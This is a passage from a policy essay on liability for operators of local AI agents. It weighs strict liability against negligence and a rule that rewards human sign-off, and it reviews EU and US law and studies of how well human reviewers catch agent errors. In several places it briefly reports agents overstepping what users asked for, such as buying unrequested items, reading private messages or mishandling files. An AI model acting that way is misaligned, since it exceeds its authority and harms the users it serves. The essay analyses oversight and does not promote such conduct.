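When victims often fail to recover, though, strict liability can be worse than negligence at getting the firm to keep its reviewer. Under strict liability, review saves the firm only the compensation it would have paid for the errors that review prevents, so the firm drops its reviewer once it pays for fewer than about 44% of its errors. Under negligence, a firm that reviews properly escapes liability for all of its errors. Review therefore saves up to $60,000 instead of $45,000, and it remains worthwhile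 as long as victims of an unreviewed agent recover for at least a third of errors. Strict liability makes recovery more likely because victims have less to prove, but whether it leads to more review depends on how much it raises the recovery rate.

Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. A supplier might notice a missing payment and report it within a day, while the bank can still reverse the transfer. Shavell showed that strict liability gives victims no reason to take such care unless the operator can reduce or avoid damages by proving that the victim was careless.

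Putting all of this on the operator also raises a fairness objection. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users, including individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear the risk of an AI system's mistakes. The objection seems strong for a shop that buys a finished product from a large company, because the company knows far more about how the product fails. It is weaker for someone who has assembled a local agent, connected it to other people's accounts and left the prompts off, since that person at least chose what the agent could reach.

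### A legal discount for human sign-off

A legislature that wants people to keep approving an agent's actions could make the operator strictly liable for harm caused by any action nobody approved. The victim would have to prove negligence only if someone had approved the action.

This split rule would help victims of unsupervised agents, who would recover more often because they would not have to prove carelessness. It would also reward proper review more than strict liability alone does, because operators who reviewed properly would escape liability entirely. In the payments example, review would save the firm $60,000 a month but prevent only $45,000 of harm. The extra $15,000 comes from the victims of errors the reviewer misses, who would no longer be compensated.

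But the reward depends on the sign-off, which a firm can give without reviewing anything. Suppose it pays a clerk 5 cents per payment to click "approve" without reading. This costs $500 a month and catches no errors. The table shows what each choice costs the firm if the court accepts a signature as supervision. In the last row, the firm actually reviews the riskiest tenth of payments, which contains 60% of the errors, and has the clerk click "approve" on the rest.

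| What the firm does | Spending on review | Harm to others | Firm's total cost under the split rule | Firm's total cost if strictly liable either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign-off | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Signature without review | $500 | $60,000 | $500 | $60,500 |
| Real review of everything | $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Real review of the riskiest tenth, signatures on the rest | $2,450 | $33,000 | $2,450 | $35,450 |

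Under the split rule, the firm's cheapest choice is the token signature, and strangers still lose $60,000 a month. They are also worse off than if the firm had openly used no reviewer, because they must now prove fault to recover.

Courts could expose some of these token signatures. A victim who learned that the clerk had approved 10,000 payments in an afternoon could easily prove negligence. If *d* is the chance of such a discovery after an error, a token signature has an expected cost to the firm of $500 plus *d* × $60,000. It stays cheaper than real review until *d* passes about 33%. A detection rate that high may be achievable against an operator this crude.

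The mixed strategy is harder to deter. The firm employs real reviewers who catch errors, and it has the records to show this. Only the 0.8 errors a month among the less risky payments are open to challenge, which puts at most $24,000 at stake. Victims would have to expose the lack of review behind the signatures on those payments about 73% of the time before the firm preferred to review everything.

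Better models make the problem worse. If errors become ten times rarer, real review is no longer worth its cost, but a signature still costs 5 cents and removes up to 60 cents of strict liability. The firm will then want the signature unless courts would see through it more than about 92% of the time. As agents improve, the people whom the split rule keeps in place will therefore increasingly be people who are not really checking anything. (How much checking human approvers do in practice is an empirical matter, which the next section takes up.)

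The split rule can also lead firms to do too much real review. A review that costs $5 per payment and prevents $4.50 of harm wastes money, but a firm facing $6 of strict liability would pay for it if nobody could sign without reviewing. Someone who values human control for its own sake might accept that waste. Token signatures are harder to defend, because they leave people formally in charge of decisions they don't make.

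### The same rule with and without a reviewer

The alternative, shown in the table's last column, is to hold the operator strictly liable whether or not a person approved the action. A signature then doesn't change what the firm owes, so paying someone to sign without reviewing wastes money. Real review is still worth paying for because it reduces the number of errors the firm pays for. Courts also don't have to decide what counts as supervision, which would be difficult for something like OpenClaw's `auto` mode.

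Only the split rule does much to encourage human decisions. The uniform rule gives the firm no extra benefit for keeping a human involved. Under it, reviewing only the riskiest tenth of payments would cost $35,000, the same as reviewing all of them. If errors were ten times rarer, the firm would do better to let the agent run without full review. Under the split rule, if signatures are honest, leaving nine-tenths of payments unsupervised would cost $26,000, compared with $20,000 for full review.

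The better rule depends on the policy's purpose. If the purpose is to reduce harm, uniform strict liability is clearly preferable, at least for operators who can pay. If it is to keep people making decisions even when they prevent little harm, the reward for sign-off has to exceed the harm it prevents, which also gives operators a reason to fake it. A legislature could reduce faking by tying the reward to something harder to fake than a signature, such as how often reviewers catch errors that an auditor has planted, but someone would have to run the audits.

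### Abbott's case against penalising machines

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) and *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that when a computer takes over a task from a person, the law should judge both by the same standard. People who cause accidents are usually liable only for negligence, while the maker of a defective machine is strictly liable. If the machine is safer than the person it replaces, the stricter rule discourages a switch that would prevent injuries.

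Abbott proposes that if a manufacturer or retailer shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, the court should apply negligence. The court would then ask whether the machine's act was careless, much as it would for a person, instead of whether the design was defective. Abbott adds that once machines are generally safer than people, courts should hold people to the machines' standard.

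Abbott wrote mainly about those who make and sell machines, but the argument also applies to operators. Suppose human clerks at the payments firm would make one error in 2,500 payments, twice the agent's rate. They would cause $120,000 of harm a month, against $60,000 for the agent working alone. If victims can prove that a clerk was careless in only a quarter of cases, the firm pays $30,000 in damages for its clerks' errors. Under a rule that is strict only for unsupervised agents, it pays $60,000 for the agent's errors. Switching to the agent would therefore halve the harm but double the firm's liability. The firm might still switch to save wages, but liability would discourage it from choosing the less harmful option.

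This is a good argument against the split rule but a weaker one against strict liability itself, because the distortion comes from applying different rules to clerks and agents. If the firm were strictly liable for both, it would pay $120,000 for the clerks and $60,000 for the agent, giving it an incentive to automate. Abbott's solution also favours the agent, at $15,000 against $30,000 if carelessness is equally hard to prove for both, but it leaves victims to bear three-quarters of the loss. However, strict liability for all human error would be a radical change to tort law, and Abbott's proposal is the smaller reform.

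Abbott's solution also depends on someone showing that the agent is safer, which is difficult with local agents. The payments firm would need months of error-free checks to justify ending universal review, and most operators change models, prompts and add-ons far too often to complete such a run. It would take less data to show only that an agent is safer than a clerk. Even so, it seems reasonable for operators to bear the cost of their agents' errors until they can produce either kind of evidence.

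### Two legislative precedents

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on AI liability, and attached a draft. The draft placed liability on operators, defined as people who control a risk connected with an AI system and benefit from running it. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry liability insurance. They could not avoid liability by showing that they had taken care or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, but they could plead force majeure. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a proven economic loss.

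For every other AI system, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. If a third party had tampered with the system and could not be traced or could not pay, the operator still had to compensate the victim. That provision could have made anyone who installed one of OpenClaw's malicious skills liable for the harm it caused others.

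The Parliament's draft divided systems by risk, with an annex to list the high-risk ones. Switching an agent's approval prompts on or off would not in itself have moved it between groups, so operators could not have avoided strict liability just by approving the agent's actions. The draft was weaker for lower-risk systems, which would probably have included an agent that tidies folders, because a log full of approvals would have been useful evidence of monitoring.

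The United Kingdom has gone further by legislating, though only for vehicles. When a person is driving, someone injured in a crash normally has to prove that a driver was careless. When a car is driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay for death, injury and most property damage without any proof of fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the policyholder made unauthorised changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to cover the policyholder's own injuries. It must still pay other victims, but it can try to recover that money from the policyholder.

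This closely resembles the split rule, with fault-based liability for people and something close to strict liability for machines. It avoids the problem of token signatures because a car is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody *needs* to monitor it, so an occasional glance at the road does not turn an automated journey into a human one. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, public authorities decide in advance which vehicles qualify as self-driving. Nobody does this for local agents, whose operators decide for themselves how much monitoring is necessary.

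The British Acts also have a different purpose, which is to get victims paid quickly and make automated vehicles easier to introduce. The 2024 Act gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answer for its driving. The UK therefore combines insurance with no-fault compensation to let people stop supervising, whereas the AI proposal would use similar tools to keep them supervising. The vehicle Acts are evidence that such tools can compensate victims, but not that they can preserve human control.

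### Europe in December 2026

The Commission never adopted the Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive, which would have kept negligence as the basic rule and helped victims prove their case. If a victim showed that a developer or operator had breached a duty of care, courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The presumption would have applied to private individuals only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

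The proposed directive would have applied to operators, and it drew its own distinction between supervised and unsupervised use. It excluded harm that followed from a person's own assessment and decision when the AI system had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace to a human than it would be without AI. It is unclear whether this exclusion would have covered an agent's action that a person had approved with one click. The question no longer matters in practice, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year.

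The revised Product Liability Directive survived. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike its predecessor from 1985, expressly treats software as a product, including AI. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive reaches developers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. It also reaches anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. It does not make people liable merely for using a product, so most operators fall outside it. (It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which matters a good deal for local agents.)

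The directive would help few of the victims in the examples so far, even in claims against developers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data they do not use for professional purposes. The accountant's client would get nothing under the directive for the order records the agent erased, because they were business data. The strangers who each lost $30,000 to wrong payments would also get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

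Those victims would have to claim against the operator under national law, which in most member states means proving fault. France is a partial exception because its civil code makes people strictly liable for things in their keeping, though lawyers disagree about whether this covers software.

National courts can still hold firms responsible for what their AI systems produce. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. The case concerned published statements rather than an agent's actions, but the same reasoning, if applied to agents, would count against an operator who relied on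 others to do the checking.

### The United States in December 2026

California has the clearest rule for operators. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to Yao, this applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. AB 316 does not create a new form of liability, so an operator with a lax set-up is not automatically liable. The operator can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and in an ordinary negligence claim the victim must still prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) proposes a similar bar, under which deployers could share liability.

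The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, both think existing law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that on 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies to disclose incidents and remedy any harm.

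Eastland also found legal experts who doubt that existing law is strong enough. There are few precedents on who pays when an agent misbehaves or on how careful companies must be. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. That uncertainty could weaken deterrence, because operators who cannot tell whether they would be liable may well assume that they would not. Bessent's remark concerns creators, so it hardly applies to someone who only downloads a model and switches off the prompts.

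Most of the bills in Congress have the same focus. One exception is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The bill would cover a local operator whose agent broke into someone's system, but not a lost file or a misdirected payment. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, is broader and would place a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). For operators,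 this would largely restate negligence law in a federal statute.

The U.S. *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, deals with operators in more detail. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so in principle it covers both the misdirected payments and the attack on the software maintainer. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, which includes the operator of a local agent.

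But the bill makes a deployer liable in only three situations:

- The deployer substantially modifies the system, which means deliberately changing its purpose, function or design in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.
- The deployer intentionally misuses the system, and the misuse causes the harm.
- The developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach, in which case the deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer.

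Turning off OpenClaw's approval prompts would probably not count as modification or misuse. The bill excludes uses the developer intended, and OpenClaw's developers have said that running without prompts is intentional. Most ordinary fine-tuning of an open-weight model would probably be excluded too, since developers publish the weights partly so people can adapt them.

The third situation is the important one for local agents because a person running a model from a foreign developer that American courts cannot reach could be held liable in the developer's place. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so this could affect a lot of operators. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the deployer could seek reimbursement from the developer, but that is worth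 little when the courts cannot reach the developer. Foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would make some of them easier to sue.

Even then, the operator would be liable for the developer's failings. A court would ask whether the model was defective or carelessly designed, and a person's approval of the action would matter only indirectly. The operator's best protection would be to choose a model whose developer is solvent and within the court's reach, and to have that developer joined as a defendant. The bill would therefore discourage the use of some open-weight models but do little to encourage human approval.

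Two newer proposals concentrate on developers. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to the title of the press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the Act is meant to hold AI developers accountable for harms caused by their agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, who according to Stanciuc would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, but it falls on the developer, which has no part in fully local operation. A developer that cannot see, log or stop what people do with its published weights can respond only by making the model safer before release or by not publishing it.

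The SAFE AI Act is mainly regulation, and it is aimed at frontier laboratories, not at people who run agents at home or in small firms. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists its main elements as safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed in early December. Under it, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

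None of these federal proposals is law, and neither the AI LEAD Act nor the SAFE AI Act would prevent states from adopting stronger protections. A state could still try to make operators strictly liable for unsupervised automation, but it would have to decide whether a signature should affect that liability.

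## Whether human sign-off reduces harm

Rewarding sign-off makes sense only if the people who sign stop some of the harm. The payments example assumed that a reviewer catches three out of four errors, and its result depends heavily on that number. Checking every payment costs $20,000 a month and the unreviewed agent does $60,000 of damage, so review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch at least a third of the errors.

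### How many bad actions reviewers stop

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment to everyday sign-off. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They stopped 59.6% of the overreach and also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Most of them allowed one fairly harmless overreach, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that item, they stopped about 68%.

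At the payments firm, a 60% catch rate would prevent $36,000 of harm a month, so review would still be worthwhile. Mistaken refusals also matter, because almost all payments are correct. A reviewer who refused 5.9% of the correct payments would delay about 590 a month, and review would no longer be worthwhile if each delay cost more than about $27.

A second group of 44 people saw only the actions that an AI reviewer had escalated, much as in OpenClaw's `auto` mode. The AI reviewer escalated ten actions, including all seven bad ones, and people then approved 46% of the bad ones. Software that blocked every escalated action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three legitimate actions.

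The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. They faced fewer prompts than the first group (about 11 instead of 18) but approved 67% of the bad actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful, although Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

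Reviewers can also miss errors that automatic checks don't catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that produced no evidence of the defect, and others saw the evidence but misread it. A court reading the logs would see that the reviewer had tested the code and approved it in good faith.

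Supervision works better when people are suspicious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people oversee an agent on websites designed to manipulate users, for instance by hiding terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, mainly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

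### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known recent measurement, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy well below their unaided level.

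In sign-off, too, the reviewer sees a finished proposal before forming an independent view. But these experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online gig workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their real job showed much weaker bias or none. Training may also help. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found far lower odds of automation bias among more advanced trainees (an odds ratio of 0.09), but the study had only 20 trainees, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

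*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This offers some reassurance that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

Accountability seems to reduce automation bias, which is the most encouraging finding for the liability proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the things that affect the strength of the bias. In a laboratory study from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Yan's participants received $10 and had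 nothing to lose by approving a bad action. An operator facing a $30,000 claim has more reason to pay attention, or to hire someone who will, so liability might raise the catch rate as well as make review worth paying for. The size of any such increase is unknown.

### Too many prompts and too few errors

People who face constant approval requests stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can generate. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. It might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often review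 succeeds, but they suggest that an operator who turns sign-off on may not leave it on for long.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks designed to induce it. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to be replacing advance approval with monitoring and intervention. A rule that rewarded only sign-off would treat their agents as unsupervised, even if this method worked better. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with the demands of real-time oversight.

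There is less evidence on time pressure. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and those under time pressure said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't show how often hurried reviewers catch errors.

Real errors are also rare, which may make them harder to catch. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions were bad, whereas the payments agent errs once in 5,000. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. A team checking payments would go about two weeks between errors, so it might well catch a smaller share of them than Yan's participants did.

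Better agents could make reviewers worse at catching errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers would still catch three-quarters of errors after a better model had made errors ten times rarer, and that share is probably too high.

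### What a person adds to a good machine

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on people working with AI, mostly older systems that did not generate text or images. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. Compared with the better of the two alone, it did worse on decisions and better on creating content. The studies from 2022–23 showed no clear overall effect.

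The newer evidence is no more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the first set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments.

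Someone who already runs an agent wants to know whether the agent with a reviewer does better than the agent alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the pair with whichever partner does better alone, so their averages don't quite match the operator's question. The two comparisons are the same only when the agent is the stronger partner, and in those cases they found in 2024 that adding a person usually made performance worse.

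The effect of sign-off also depends on what the reviewer can change. In many human–AI experiments, the person gives the final answer and can replace a correct one with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a payment cannot enter a wrong account number, and at worst holds up a good payment. A clerk's review can therefore help even when the agent is much better than the clerk at making payments, as long as the clerk notices some of the agent's errors.

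Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they treat this as a hypothesis to test in further experiments. For the payments firm, dividing the work this way might mean having the reviewer phone a supplier whose bank details have changed, instead of rereading a form the agent has already read.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error is an obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper that drew on accidents such as Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company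 behind it.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Htin regards the distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that nearly always works. This explanation has some merit, but streaming a programme is more than a lapse of attention, and a driver who has too little support can still be at fault.

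Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader objection in 2022, after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. Green also found that the policies legitimise poor systems, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who has the last word. Green proposes instead that the agency justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it. If the law gave firms a discount for human sign-off, a firm could also answer criticism by pointing to its reviewers.

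Htin argues that if a law requires people to catch errors that nobody can reliably catch, any failure of the machine puts the reviewer in breach. The reviewer then carries the liability but does little to prevent harm. Ordinary negligence law can have the opposite result and leave the reviewer free of liability. Htin gives the example of an AI system that detects tumours from patterns doctors cannot see. The burden of verifying its output is effectively infinite, so under Hand's formula a doctor who doesn't verify it may not be negligent, and the victim may have nobody to sue.

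The strength of this objection depends on who reviews the actions. Many people who run local agents approve the actions themselves. It is hard to see them as scapegoats, because they chose the agent, set its permissions and can switch it off. The objection is much stronger for a clerk who has to approve thousands of payments and has no say over the software. Employers normally pay for their employees' negligence, so the clerk is unlikely to owe damages but may lose the job. An outside contractor is more likely to owe damages, because firms are generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness. If human sign-off reduced the operator's liability, a firm might hire contractors to sign for that reason. If the operator is strictly liable regardless of who signed, blaming the reviewer does not help it in court.

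### Testing the reviewer

An operator can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. The payments firm has only two real errors a month, far too few to measure a catch rate. If it planted 100 false payments a month, at an extra review cost of $200, it could estimate the rate to within about nine percentage points. About one payment in 100 would then be bad, which, given Wolfe's result, should also make the reviewers more alert. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because if they were all as obvious as a failed test, the exercise would not reveal the weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues found.

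The firm's record of refusals also helps show how many errors its reviewers catch. A team that catches three-quarters of the errors should refuse about nine bad payments in six months, and the chance of its refusing none would be about 1 in 8,000. A log with no refusals would therefore be strong evidence that the team catches fewer than that. Reviewers need real authority to refuse, because someone whose manager complains about every delayed payment will soon learn to approve.

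A minimum review time is easier to enforce but is weaker evidence of careful review. With a 30-second minimum, a clerk would need about 83 hours to approve 10,000 payments, which makes token signatures more expensive, but the clerk could still sign without reading anything.

Operators can also change the reviewer's task. Htin favours "friction roles", in which a person must do some active work before accepting the machine's answer. For example, a judge might have to record reasons for a sentence before seeing an algorithm's risk score. At the payments firm, the reviewer could type in the account number from the invoice before seeing the one the agent chose. Htin would also require firms to train reviewers on how the system fails, as American rail rules already require for train automation.

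With these methods, review need not be a formality, at least for tasks where a person can recognise an error. They are less useful for someone who runs an agent alone, because anyone who plants errors for themselves already knows about them. An insurer or the agent's software would have to plant them instead.

### Driverless cars

Machines may do some tasks more safely with no human involved. The best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared its crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the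 police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 per million for human drivers.

Waymo publishes its own comparison over a much greater distance, and it also released an earlier study based on third-party insurance claims. The claims data are the most relevant to liability because they count demands for compensation.

| Data | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference per mile |
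|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes from 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas, 222 billion miles, no freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, crashes through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
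| Waymo, liability claims | 25.3 million | The overall driving population | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer bodily injury claims |

Waymo has an interest in its own figures, but the independent study found results in the same direction. Part of the difference in injuries arises because 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurance trade association NAMIC still wants credible data on claims and repair costs before its members price automated miles differently.

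All three rows compare a machine with the human driver it replaced, not with the same machine under supervision. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened with a person supervising, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but Waymo releases mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate. A safety driver might prevent some crashes, but the same article warns that supervising partly automated cars leads to fatigue and misplaced trust.

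A fully liable robotaxi company would save money by not employing a safety driver, even one who prevented every crash. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a car travels about 780,000 miles between crashes. If it averages 15 miles an hour and the driver earns $20 an hour, each crash prevented would cost about $1 million in wages, and two-thirds of the 64 crashes injured nobody.

### What carries over to other agents

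A car's good safety record on some roads may not extend to others. The crash comparisons exclude freeways, and California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Regulators said three cars had driven into construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that two recalls followed within days. They concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions. Earlier that month, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo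 vehicles behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Local agents are much further from having such a record. One company runs all of Waymo's cars, counts their miles, reports their crashes to a regulator and can update them all. Each operator of a local agent chooses a different mix of model, permissions and add-ons, and nobody counts the actions. A misdirected payment may go unnoticed for months, whereas a crash is obvious at once. Agents also read text from strangers, some of whom are trying to mislead them. The safety of driverless cars is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of letting a local agent act without review.

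Still, some agents will probably earn such a record on narrow tasks, and a reviewer could then do more harm than good. Suppose the payments agent improves until it errs once in 50,000 payments, and its reviewers can edit payments as well as refuse them. They correct half of its errors but introduce a new one in every 50,000 payments. Average harm rises from $6,000 a month to $9,000, and the firm also has to pay the reviewers. If the firm is liable for all the harm, it would save money by removing them even if they worked for free. This incentive grows as liability reflects the harm more accurately, so weak enforcement would only reduce it.

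## Operators who cannot pay for the harm they cause

A stricter liability rule would help more victims win in court, but it would not increase the amount the operator could pay them. In the payments example, a firm that could pay each victim at most $10,000 saved money by dropping its reviewer, even though review prevented more harm than it cost.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive

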